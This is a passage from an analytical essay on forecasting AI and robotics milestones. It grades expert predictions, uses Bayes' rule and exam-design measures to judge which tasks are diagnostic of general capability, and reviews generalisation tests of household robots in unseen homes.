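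In 2016 the typical respondent gave laundry a 90% chance within ten years, and running and Lego 50% each. Those ten years ended in mid-2026. If running counts as met and the other two do not, the penalties (squared errors) are 0.81 for laundry and 0.25 each for running and Lego. The average is 0.44, much worse than the 0.25 earned by giving every task a 50% chance. If a lenient judge accepts the folding robots, the laundry penalty drops to 0.01 and the average to a respectable 0.17. With only three items, the experts' score depends heavily on whether those robots count.

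### Why the 2016 survey looked accurate and the 2022 one did not

Alexander graded both surveys in 2023 and found that the 2016 respondents had done well and the 2022 respondents badly. The 2016 respondents had been too early on six tasks and too late on six, and only one result fell outside their 90% confidence range. Their prediction that AI would write a competent high-school history essay in 2023 was about right. AI had already done nine of the tasks in the 2022 survey, all sooner than the median forecast, and the respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so soon.

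Some of those nine milestones had already been met when the 2022 survey went out. A program had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected this in 2027. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey closed and met five more milestones, which respondents had expected to be four to ten years away. Alexander also compared the order in which respondents expected the tasks to be achieved with the actual order, and found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The task they expected first, beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, had still not been achieved.

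Alexander argues that people answer such questions by judging how hard a task sounds and converting that into a respectable-sounding delay. Easy things are a few years off, moderately hard things five or ten, and very hard things fifty, whatever the current date. Platt's law, an old joke about AI, is similarly that the big breakthrough is always thirty years away. If a task that always sounds six years away happens in 2023, the people asked in 2016 look prescient and those asked in 2022 look foolish, even though both gave the same answer. Between the two surveys, the median date for a task slipped by three years, about half the slip expected if people had always given the same delay.

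Forecasts for physical milestones mostly stayed about the same number of years away between 2016 and 2022. Forecasters put laundry five and a half years away in 2016 and five years away in 2022, and they put running ten years away both times. A robot ran the distance in April 2026, so the 2016 forecast was exactly right and the 2022 forecast was six years too late, but there is no reason to think the 2016 group knew more about robot running. Lego is a partial exception, since its forecast fell from ten years away to five. In 2023 the running forecast moved earlier by roughly three and a half years, while the forecasts for laundry, Lego and trucks barely changed.

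### Two sceptics who put dates on their views

Rodney Brooks published a table of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded himself every year since. Many take the form "no earlier than" a given year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) says that the predictions held up pretty well but were "a little too optimistic" overall, which surprised readers who had thought him gloomy. In mid-2026 he retired the long tables and judged several predictions before their dates. He had predicted that robots would not be deployed before 2028 to help elderly people with several tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing, or to carry parcels from a van into a house. He now thinks both are much further away. He had also hoped for a laboratory robot, from 2026 onward, that could get around almost any American home, with its stairs and clutter, but says that nobody has shown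 one. His newest forecast is that the dexterity of deployed humanoid robots will stay "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036.

Brooks's record is better than the surveys', partly because of his experience as co-founder of a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. But his predictions were also easier to get right. "No earlier than 2028" comes true if nothing happens before then, so in a slow field a cautious forecaster can score well without knowing much about the timing. Brooks is also the only judge of his predictions. Waymo already carries passengers between places they choose with nobody at the wheel, yet he still counts as open his prediction that no major American city would have such a service before 2032, because Waymo's cars have remote human helpers. Another judge might mark it wrong. His objection is reasonable, since human help affects both the cost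 and the meaning of the achievement, but he decides when to apply it, and he waived it for a separate prediction about the number of cities.

In 2022 Gary Marcus, the psychologist who helped to plan the Ikea test, offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AI would fail at least three of five tasks by the end of 2029. One task was to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, an extension of Wozniak's coffee test. The other four, such as explaining a film or writing a long program without bugs, need no body, so Musk could have won even if no robot learned to cook. He did not take the bet. In late 2024 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, bet Marcus at ten to one that AI would manage eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, but the kitchen task is not among them. Marcus's only physical forecast therefore has no counterparty and is still open. As of early 2026, Rivière and Denain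 had found no robot that had attempted a whole recipe.

### Expert panels since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists and other experts, alongside "superforecasters" chosen for their past accuracy. Its definition of artificial general intelligence excludes physical work, and it asked about robotics in a separate round. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey in April and May, defines such intelligence as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would vote that such a system exists before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it happens.

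The same round shows how quickly software forecasts become outdated. The experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The best model's figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and a new model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

The closest thing to a live public forecast for robots is the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*, on whether such a robot will be on sale for under $20,000 and able to learn new tasks from video. The 112 forecasters put the chance at 74%. Their reasons include cheap Chinese humanoids, many of which already cost less than $20,000. The price condition is therefore nearly met, and the outcome depends on what a judge will accept as general-purpose and as learning from video. A yes would be weak evidence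 that the robot could do anything useful in a house.

### Physical and cognitive errors compared

The researchers' largest errors on cognitive work were all in expecting milestones too late. In 2023 they expected a machine to wire a house before one solved a long-standing mathematics problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. They expected the mathematics after 2047. In November 2026 AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, and no robot has wired a house. The panel did somewhat better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. That forecast was reasonable in form, but the event came about a year after it was published.

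The 2023 respondents also named an occupation they thought would be among the last for machines to take over. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, followed by science, healthcare, management and the arts. No manual trade made the top five. Since the respondents wrote code and proved theorems, this may be because people find it easiest to imagine the difficulty of their own job.

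Forecasts of physical milestones have been both too early and too late. The 2016 laundry forecast was at least four years too early if the milestone is still unmet, and the 2022 running forecast was six years too late. Robots' legs may have improved faster than their hands. The direction of the error may also depend on the standard the robot has to meet. Holson was too pessimistic about when a robot would first do a chore on video, while the survey respondents were too optimistic about when a robot would do a chore as fast as a shop assistant. Both patterns are plausible, but each rests on two or three cases.

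Of the five physical items in the table, only running is close to settled. The surveys also asked when machines could take over from surgeons and retail salespeople, but the 2016 forecasts for those, 2053 and 2031, are not yet due. Only three of the 32 tasks that appear in all three surveys need a robot, and the 2016 medians for those three rest on about thirty answers each. The three surveys aren't independent tests, because their respondents came from overlapping populations and tended to guess in the same ways. Using these results to correct other forecasts, such as by adding five years to any forecast for a task that needs hands, would be a mistake. The 2022 laundry forecast will be exactly right if a robot folds shirts as fast as a shop employee next spring.

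## What makes a task diagnostic of general capability?

A milestone task is diagnostic of general capability if generally capable systems pass it and narrow systems fail. No real task separates the two perfectly, so a task's diagnostic value depends on how often each kind of system would pass. For example, if a machine that can only fold laundry could do it at shop speed, even an exactly correct forecast of when robots will reach that speed would be a poor warning of general capability.

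### How far a pass should move a forecast

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, is simplest in terms of odds. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 20% chance is 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 0.25. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

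The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. When a robot passes a task, the likelihood ratio for the hypothesis that the robot is general is the pass rate of general robots divided by the pass rate of narrow ones.

Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a new robot is general. A general robot would pass the test 80% of the time, because even a capable one sometimes drops a screw. If narrow robots pass 40% of the time, a general robot is twice as likely to pass, so a pass doubles the odds that the new robot is general from 0.25 to 0.5, which is a probability of 33%. If narrow robots pass only 2% of the time, a general robot is 40 times as likely to pass, so a pass raises the odds to 10 and the probability to 91%.

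In a hypothetical group of 100 robots, 20 are general, and 16 of those pass each test. Of the 80 narrow robots, 32 also pass the easier test, which is two-thirds of all its passes, but only one or two pass the harder test.

The same rule covers failures, using the failure rates. The table shows both results for three imaginary tests, always starting from 20%.

| General robots that pass | Narrow robots that pass | Chance the robot is general after a pass | Chance after a failure |
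|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 33% | 8% |
| 80% | 2% | 91% | 5% |
| 20% | 0.5% | 91% | 17% |

A failure is nearly equally strong evidence in the top two rows, because its weight depends mainly on how reliably general robots pass, but the weight of a pass differs greatly between them. The bottom row could describe a socket repair in which most grippers are too thick to fit behind the plate. Few robots of any kind succeed, so a failure barely changes the forecast, but a pass is as strong evidence of general capability as in the row above.

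What a success means also depends on how likely people thought it was that the robot was general before the test, so they can disagree about the result even if they agree on what the task demands. A sceptic who started at 1% would end at 29% after a pass on either of the harder tests.

A task that only a general system could pass would be perfectly diagnostic, but it would give no advance warning, because nothing would pass it until general capability had arrived. A forecaster who wants warning has to test another hypothesis, such as "general capability will arrive within three years". The arithmetic stays the same, but the pass rates are much harder to estimate because they now describe what robots can do in the years before an event that nobody has seen.

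### What chess turned out to measure

For decades, chess was the leading candidate for a diagnostic task. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon conceded that the problem might have no practical importance but hoped that solving it would help with more significant ones. Douglas Hofstadter went further in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He speculated that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry. He thought that narrow systems had almost no chance of passing this test, which by Bayes' rule would make passing it strong evidence of general intelligence.

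IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) describes a machine with 480 chips built only for chess. Each chip examined at least two million positions a second, and an ordinary computer would have needed up to 40,000 instructions to do the same work for one position. Ernest Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* points out that Deep Blue could not say whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. Davis thought the win had thoroughly disproved Hofstadter's prediction, but that Hofstadter was right about something deeper, because Kasparov had won an earlier match by stepping back from the game and finding the machine's weak points. The improved Deep Blue won the rematch without being able to do this.

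Strong chess play now tends to identify specialised systems rather than general ones. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* says that specialised engines would undoubtedly beat every frontier model. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ChessArena*, tested 13 language models in more than 800 games, and none beat an engine set to the level of a human amateur. Some lost to an opponent that moved at random. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes Queen, a language model trained specifically on chess, which outrated the general models Sol and Gemini by more than 600 and 450 points respectively but trailed Leela, a pure chess engine. General language models are not yet generally capable in the full sense, but they can do far more kinds of work than Leela can. If, again using illustrative figures, such models beat a grandmaster 5% of the time and chess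 engines 95% of the time, a win lowers the chance that the winner is a general model from 20% to about 1%.

Some of the language models' failures have little to do with chess. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), 14.4% of Claude Opus's answers were not valid chess notation, compared with 0.07% for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning. These answers counted as illegal moves, so Claude's score partly reflects how it writes its answers, much as a robot's score on the socket task partly reflects the thickness of its gripper.

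Steve Newman's *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes a cycle in which someone proposes a test of intelligence, someone else writes a program that passes, and everyone then decides that the test never required intelligence because they can see how the program works. People often criticize this as moving the goalposts, but it is sometimes justified. Deep Blue's design showed that narrow machines could pass the chess test far more easily than Hofstadter had supposed, which is a good reason to lower the likelihood ratio. Lowering the ratio for every machine whose workings people understand isn't justified, because then no pass could ever count. A forecaster can guard against this by writing down beforehand which methods would count as narrow.

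### Ways to pass without general ability

Deep Blue passed the chess test using special-purpose machinery. An equivalent for replacing a wall socket would be a device that clamps onto the wall, pulls out one standard model and pushes in another. Such a device might be an excellent product, but its success would not be evidence that a machine could fix a tap.

Even a general-purpose system can do well on a task by training on that exact task. Newman says that GPT-4 passed the bar exam by memorising a huge library of training material. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on chess and got results approaching those of much larger reasoning models. Apprentices practise too, so some practice is fine, but a task becomes less diagnostic when the practice covers the test itself. A forecaster can detect this only by measuring transfer to other tasks.

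A team can also adapt the surroundings to the robot. The furniture robot at Berkeley had a plank with special handles, and Google mapped its roads before driving them. For the socket repair, the team might screw a new fitting to a workshop board at chest height, with clean wires cut to the right length. The robot would still perform every step of the repair, but it would face none of the surprises that make the job hard in an old house.

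Hidden human help can make a machine look more capable than it is. The Turk, a chess-playing "automaton" first shown in Vienna in 1770, had a human player inside its cabinet. The modern equivalent is a remote operator who takes over for a few seconds at the hardest step.

If a task's criteria are loose, a system can pass through luck or a stunt. Newman says that machines were "passing" the Turing test as far back as the 1960s, mainly because the judges were unqualified. For robots, the most common loophole is probably unlimited attempts. If a narrow robot succeeds 2% of the time, as in the table's second row, and its makers film fifty independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 64%. A general robot would almost certainly succeed at least once too, so the likelihood ratio falls from 40 to about 1.6. A viewer who sees only the successful video should therefore raise their probability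 that the robot is general from 20% to 28%, rather than to 91%. The same problem arises when fifty teams each try once, because the news will cover the one that succeeded.

All five routes become more common once a task is famous. The 2% figure covers narrow robots built for other purposes. A medal or a headline gives engineers a reason to build a narrow robot for the task, which raises the pass rate of narrow systems even though the task's wording hasn't changed. A forecaster should therefore estimate how often narrow robots would pass if a competent team built them to pass cheaply.

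### Item discrimination

People who design exams have a measure for how well a question separates strong candidates from weak ones. They rank the candidates by total score, take a top group and a bottom group of equal size (often 27% of the candidates each), and calculate the question's discrimination index:

D = (U − L) / n

The discrimination index, D, is (U − L)/n, where U is the number in the top group who got the question right, L is the number in the bottom group who did, and n is the size of each group. If 24 of the top 27 trainee electricians can identify a faulty earth connection and only 9 of the bottom 27 can, D is 15/27, or 0.56. A question that everybody gets right has a D of zero, and a negative D means the weaker candidates do better.

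Item response theory, a later approach, replaces the two groups with a curve. The probability that a candidate of ability θ succeeds is

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty b is the ability at which a candidate has an even chance of passing. The discrimination a sets how steeply that chance rises with ability near b. If a is large, candidates slightly below b nearly always fail and candidates slightly above it nearly always pass.

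The discrimination index (D) and the likelihood ratio rank tasks differently because D is a difference between pass rates and the likelihood ratio is a ratio of them. If general robots are the top group and narrow robots the bottom group, the three tests in the earlier table have D values of 0.40, 0.78 and 0.195. Exam designers commonly reject questions with a D below about 0.2, so they would reject the third test, even though passing it is as strong evidence of generality as passing the second. Their rule makes sense for exams, which have to sort everyone who sits them, because a question that nearly everyone fails does little sorting. A forecaster looking for a single informative pass can still use such a test, even if many failures on it provide little information.

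Transferring a human test to machines creates another problem, because D depends on both the question and the people who answered it. Trainees who can explain why a circuit needs an earth wire can usually fit one, because they learned both on the same course, so a written question about earthing is a rough test of practical skill. A language model can give the explanation but cannot fit the wire without hands. Nobody has shown that the correlation between these two abilities in people also holds among machines.

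Exam designers also remove questions that all the candidates get right. An electrician's exam doesn't test whether a trainee can find the kitchen, pick up a dropped screw or tell a wall from a painted-over access panel, because the discrimination index (D) of those items would be close to zero among people. Among robots, it could be the highest on the exam. An exam that distinguishes well between electricians may therefore leave out many of the tasks that would reveal differences in capability between robots.

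Recalculating the discrimination index D for machines requires a top group of generally capable robots, and none exist. A developer could use the best current robots instead, but items would then score well for picking out whatever those robots share, which might be a large training budget or a particular gripper.

### Warning signals that have a track record

Economists predicting currency crises face a milder form of this problem. Reinhart, Kaminsky and Lizondo (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, proposed monitoring several economic variables and treating an unusual value as a warning of a crisis within 24 months. Each month then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether there was a warning and whether a crisis followed in that time.

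| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A: good signal | B: false alarm |
| No warning | C: missed crisis | D: correct silence |

They score each variable by its noise-to-signal ratio:

noise-to-signal ratio = [B / (B + D)] ÷ [A / (A + C)]

The numerator is the share of calm months with a false alarm, and the denominator is the share of pre-crisis months with a warning. The ratio is the inverse of a warning's likelihood ratio, so lower is better, and a variable that scores one or more is worthless. The first two robot tests in the earlier table would score 0.5 and 0.025.

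Researchers need past crises to set the alarm level. Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, repeated the study with 70 crises in 20 countries between 1970 and 1995. For each variable, Edison tried cut-offs between the most extreme 10% and the most extreme 20% of its values in each country, and kept the one with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio. The best variable was the exchange rate, adjusted for prices and compared with its trend. A crisis followed 59% of its warnings, compared with 8% of the warnings from the gap between banks' lending and deposit rates.

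An indicator with a low ratio can still miss many crises. When Edison extended the study to 28 countries, the exchange rate again had the best ratio but ranked only 15th for the share of crises it warned of at least once. It gave long runs of correct warnings before some crises and none before many others. Similarly, a milestone task could have almost no false passes, yet general capability could arrive by another path before any system passes it.

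Even 70 crises did not produce stable results. In the original study, 13 of the 14 variables gave at least one warning before at least half of the crises. In Edison's repetition only seven did, although both studies used International Monetary Fund data. Edison concluded that the method could point to countries that needed a closer look but often missed crises or predicted ones that never came. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises*, a later review, also mentions the high rate of false alarms and adds that the method cannot predict when a crisis will happen.

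For general capability, cells A and C are both empty. The formula's denominator is zero divided by zero, so we cannot calculate the ratio or use it to decide how strict a task should be. Cells B and D have entries because machines have been passing milestones for decades without general capability following. Deep Blue's win, for example, is a false alarm for any warning period shorter than 29 years. We can therefore use the record to discredit a kind of milestone, but not to confirm one.

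The 24-month limit is still worth copying. A warning without a time limit can never be counted as a false alarm, because its supporters can always reply that general capability is still on the way. How many false alarms to accept is a separate matter of preference. *An Early Warning System for Systemic Banking Crises* (O'Brien and Wosser, 2018) uses a "usefulness" score that accounts for policymakers' preferences. A government planning for mass unemployment might accept several false alarms to avoid one missed warning, while an investor who loses money on each false alarm might not.

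### Proxies and job benchmarks

Newman traces many failed milestones to proxies, questions that stand in for the real one because they are easier to mark. Chess stood in for reasoning and the bar exam for practising law. A proxy is usually easy to mark because its setting is closed, such as a board with 64 squares or an exam whose booklet contains everything the candidate needs. A closed setting also allows solutions that work nowhere else, so proxies keep turning out easier for machines than the real task. He thinks it is no coincidence that progress on artificial problems has often beaten expectations while self-driving cars have fallen short.

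He recommends real tasks that have economic consequences, are clearly defined, and are hard to pass by luck. He thought only two of the about ten candidates in his own essay met all his requirements: doing laundry in a random house and acing the Putnam exam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. AI has since advanced much faster in mathematics than robots have in housework, and nobody has yet shown a robot doing laundry reliably in several strangers' homes. The two tasks therefore indicate different capabilities, even though both met his requirements.

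Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) makes a similar complaint about tests of office work. Its main example is GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations. Models matched industry experts on GDPval within months of its release, but the effects on the economy remained muted. The article attributes this gap to the need for quick and repeatable marking, which restricts benchmarks to clean tasks with a definite end. But the muted effects might reflect slow adoption rather than a bad test, because GDPval was less than five months old at the time and employers seldom reorganise work that fast.

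The article's own experiment is more persuasive. The writer gave AI agents three jobs from an ordinary week at Epoch AI, a research organisation. One agent rebuilt an interactive economic model as a working website, but its predictions were wrong. Another wrote an article that still needed rewriting from scratch after about forty comments. In the dullest job, moving a finished article between websites, the best attempt copied the main text but made up the footnotes. Agents have improved since February 2026, but the article's main point doesn't depend on those failures. If AI took over all three jobs, the writer would spend the time on whatever AI still did badly, so a list of completed tasks overstates how much of an occupation machines can do. Similarly, an electrician whose robot changes sockets would spend the time saved on work the robot does badly.

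A week later, Brand and Burnham (2026), also at Epoch AI, defended benchmarks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, though more as help with separate tasks than as a replacement for workers. They compared the best scores from the same month on three benchmarks of digital work: 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents, which puts irrelevant files in the agent's way, and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance projects that took people 29 hours on average. The tasks differ in length and subject as well as realism, so the gap has several causes. But the GDPval score alone would have given a very different picture of AI at work. Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 429*, was more hopeful about GDPval and thought it might become as good a guide to AI's effect on the economy as an established coding benchmark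 is to its effect on programming.

Benchmarks also have an advantage over a single milestone because they contain many items. Likelihood ratios multiply when results are independent, so three passes on tasks with a modest ratio of 2 have a combined ratio of 8 and would move a forecaster from 20% to 67%. If one trick passes all three, the second and third add no evidence. GDPval's 1,320 tasks all come with everything needed to finish them, so a model that does well only under that condition benefits on every item. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also finds that models now saturate benchmarks within months, even those meant to stay hard for years. Ten sockets on one workshop wall amount to little more than one physical test, because the same preparation covers them all. Ten sockets in ten strangers' houses are much closer to ten tests, because a team cannot easily prepare for them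 without building a robot that copes with houses in general.

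## How are novelty and variable surroundings tested?

A new house changes several parts of a job at once, and a robot may cope with some changes but not others. For example, a robot may have to fit a shut-off valve to the pipe under a kitchen sink in a house with pipework of unknown age. It must turn off the water, drain the pipe and cut out a short section. Then it slides a nut and a soft metal ring over each cut end, pushes the valve into the gap and tightens the nuts until the rings grip the pipe. This is routine on modern copper. An older pipe may be lead, which needs a different fitting, or copper in an inch size that a metric ring may not seal, or copper that corrosion has thinned from the inside.

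A tester can make any of six things new.

| What is new | Example in the valve job |
|---|---|
| Object | A make of valve or a pipe material that was absent from training |
| Place | A kitchen the robot has never entered, with the pipe behind a washing machine |
| Starting state | Paint over the nuts, water still in the pipe, or an old repair wrapped in tape |
| Tool | A type of pipe cutter the robot has not used |
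| Instruction | "Let me change this tap without turning off the whole house" instead of "fit a valve here" |
| Task | Fitting a valve, for a robot that has only practised cutting pipe and tightening nuts |

Companies that announce results from unseen homes have usually changed the place and the objects but kept chores the robot practised elsewhere. Unusual starting states get less attention. Rivière and Denain list nearly full dishwashers and dried-on food among the problems household robots have yet to solve.

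### Skill and the efficiency of learning it

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a high score is weak evidence of a system's intelligence unless the score accounts for how the system achieved it. He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. A fair measure therefore has to allow for the system's priors (what it knew at the start), its experience (what it has practised) and how hard it is to generalise from these to the test tasks. With unlimited priors or experience, developers can build a system that is highly skilled at many tasks but has almost no ability to generalise.

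Suppose two robots each fit a valve in eight out of ten unfamiliar kitchens, but one was trained on five hours of recorded valve fitting and the other on 5,000 hours covering nearly every combination of pipe and fitting. Either would suit a homeowner who needs a valve fitted. But the first team could probably teach its robot to replace a tap within a week, while the second might need another 5,000 hours of recordings. A milestone meant to warn of general capability therefore needs a limit on task-specific data, because otherwise both robots would pass.

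Ten hours of training per task would be a reasonable limit, since Physical Intelligence and Xiaomi typically needed less. The limit should also cover closely related tasks, such as fitting taps, or a team could train on those for thousands of hours.

Chollet's definition has critics. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is nothing more than that. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of general AI, notes that Chollet's is hard to satisfy just by adding training data, but warns that the abstract puzzles he uses as a test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. A forecaster can avoid both problems by using Chollet's limit on practice without adopting his definition or puzzles.

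Pretraining makes novelty harder to judge. Li (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, describes GEN-1.5, a robot foundation model from the company Generalist. A person demonstrates a task once, for 3 to 12 seconds, with a pair of simple handheld grippers. The robot then attempts the task with the objects in new positions, without retraining. In another test, researchers taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then swapped the brush for a banana, and the robot swept with the banana. When they gave it a dustpan instead, it pushed the blocks onto the pan with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl.

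GEN-1.5 needs very little task-specific data, but most of its experience came earlier, in pretraining. Generalist compares the demonstration to reminding the model of something it can almost do already, and the company had collected more than 500,000 hours of data by April 2026. This earlier experience matters less for a warning sign than for Chollet's definition, because developers pay for pretraining once and spread the cost over every later job, but must collect task-specific data for each new one. A sensible rule would strictly limit task-specific data and require the team to publish what the pretraining contained.

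### Grading the distance from training

Roboticists have often tested generalisation in whatever way suited the model they were presenting. In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) propose a common scheme. It starts with a base task the robot can practise and changes one thing at a time. They classify each change by whether it alters what the robot's cameras see, the wording of the instruction, or the movements an expert would make. These three criteria give seven possible combinations, which they divide into 22 finer types of change.

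Repainting the pipe changes only its appearance, because the robot should move as before. Replacing "fit a shut-off valve" with "install a shut-off valve" changes only the wording of the instruction. A wider pipe changes both the appearance and the movements required. A corroded pipe that looks sound changes only the movements required, because the robot has to grip it more gently to avoid crushing it.

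Gao and colleagues then tested three openly available vision-language-action models on four simple kitchen tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate. They fine-tuned each model on 10 to 50 demonstrations per task in the test kitchen, tested 55 changes, and gave each model five attempts under every condition, for a total of 885 trials. The models struggled with most types of change. They handled visual changes, other than a new camera angle, better than changes that required different movements.

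The models were also weak at understanding altered instructions, even though each was built on a language model. A much larger language model raised the average score on these changes from 18% to 35%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Larger and more varied robot data had a clearer effect, raising the score from 22% to 48% on changes that affected both appearance and movement.

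The most useful result for choosing milestones is that models' performance on one category of change barely predicted their performance on another. Models that did well on one visual change tended to do well on others, with an average correlation of 0.84, but the average correlation between different categories was 0.02. This estimate rests on only a few models, but it suggests that a robot's success with a repainted pipe is almost no help in predicting how it would manage an unfamiliar size of pipe.

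The scheme leaves out much of what makes old pipework difficult. It includes hidden changes, such as friction and fragility, but neither of the paper's two sets of experiments tested them. It also treats changes one at a time, while an old house combines many. A robot that handles each of five independent changes 80% of the time would handle all five together about 33% of the time.

A test can also differ too much from a model's training to be informative. *MESA* (2026), a newer framework, distinguishes new combinations of skills, new meanings and new spatial arrangements. It tested three Physical Intelligence models, trained on recordings of real robots, in the MESA simulator with no further training. The models completed between 0.2% and 1.8% of the intermediate steps, too few to show which model was best. A robot trained entirely on modern plumbing might do equally badly on lead pipes,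 and its failure would not show how well it handles smaller changes.

### Robots in unseen homes

In 2025 Physical Intelligence tested whether training on data from many homes prepares a robot for a new one. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained partly on about 400 hours of recordings from wheeled robots in about 100 homes. These recordings made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training, and the rest came from other robots, the web and other sources.

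The team tested the robots in three real homes that were not in the training data. The robots had to put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten trials for each chore. They did consistently well, but the scoring was generous because it gave credit for each completed step. A robot that put half the dishes in the sink scored about 50%. Partial credit makes sense for dishes but not for the valve, because a pipe with one loose nut still leaks.

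The team also trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations to see how the number of locations affected performance. Each version got the same number of distinct examples, so that any improvement would come from the variety of places and not from the amount of data. They tested the versions on four chores, including making a bed, in mock kitchens and bedrooms. Performance generally improved as the number of locations rose.

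To measure how much an unfamiliar room hurt the robot's performance, they trained another model on data from the test rooms themselves. The 104-location model did about as well, so for these chores an unfamiliar room had become almost as easy as a familiar one. This result also depended on the recordings from other robots and the other broad data. Without them, even a model trained on data from the test rooms did much worse.

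A separate experiment with the same models tested new objects by having the robot pick up a named item and put it in the right place. Performance improved as the models were trained in more locations, but it improved faster for new examples of familiar kinds of object than for kinds the robot had never seen. This suggests that training in a hundred homes may prepare a robot for drawers and dishes but not for old pipes, because a hundred kitchens would contain thousands of plates but perhaps only one or two lead pipes.

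The largest test so far in unseen homes is Figure's 30-home trial of its Helix 2.5 model in September 2026. Adcock (2026), the company's chief executive, announced on X that Figure had rented the homes and was "doing tasks without any new training". Figure had not trained the model in those homes, but 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* explains that it had trained the model on all three chores using recordings from other places. An AI model and human reviewers checked that the particular toys, towels and bedding in the test were new to this training data.

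Figure's rules were stricter than those for π0.5. To pass the tidying task, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, with no partial credit, and any safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports 237 successes in 420 attempts, an average of 14 attempts per home, with evaluators who did not know which model they were judging.

Helix 2.5 scored 56%, against 9% for Figure's comparison model, which had no pretraining. Few leading robot developers now skip pretraining, so a comparison with Figure's previous model, Helix 02, is more informative. Helix 02 needed data from the place where it would work. In 30 homes it had never seen, Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate, using half as much data to adapt to the chores.

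极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports in its headline that Figure's peers say the model cannot generalise at all. This criticism is fair if it refers to new tasks, which Figure did not test, but it goes too far if it refers to new places and objects, because chance cannot explain 237 complete successes in unfamiliar homes.

### New tasks

The best evidence about new tasks comes from π0.7, a later model from Physical Intelligence. The model could press the plunger of a French press, scoop rice into a cooker and wipe a pair of headphones without any robot recordings of those tasks. Longer jobs, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, were too complex for it to do from a simple request, so a person had to coach it with instructions such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". The developers then used the coaching sessions to train the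 part of the system that chooses the next step. After that, the robot worked by itself about as well as it had with a coach, although nobody had steered its arms to teach it.

If the same method worked for the valve, a plumber could teach a robot by talking to it for an afternoon. But the robot would already need the component skills, and tightening a nut just enough to stop a leak without damaging the pipe is more delicate than closing an air fryer.

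Another approach is to let a general AI model control the robot directly. *OpenRUA* (2026) describes a system in which Claude Opus 5 operates a simulated robot through its ordinary software controls. On multi-step tasks from the RoboCasa365 benchmark, it succeeded 26.3% of the time on tasks from the training set and 28.1% on unseen ones. A trained robot model, RLDX-1, fell to 5.0% on the unseen tasks. Claude had practised neither set, so similar scores would be expected, but its score on the unseen tasks was still more than five times RLDX-1's.

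In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 22.48% on the RoboDojo benchmark with no training as a robot controller, about three points more than the best public robot model. It led on generalisation and open-ended tasks but trailed on precision, memory and long tasks. On the push_T task, Astra succeeded 60% of the time, while no trained model exceeded 0.7%. On another task, Astra never succeeded, while the best trained model succeeded 90% of the time.

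In late 2026, the systems that cope best with unfamiliar tasks tend to be clumsy, while the most precise systems tend to need practice. Fitting a valve to old pipework requires adaptability and precision in the same attempt, so it tests general capability better than an unfamiliar job that tolerates rough handling or a delicate job on a workbench. Speed is also an obstacle. In the MESA tests, GPT-6.1 Sol controlled a simulated robot and typically spent 13 times as long thinking as the robot spent moving, which would be a serious problem during a leak.

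### The OECD's scales

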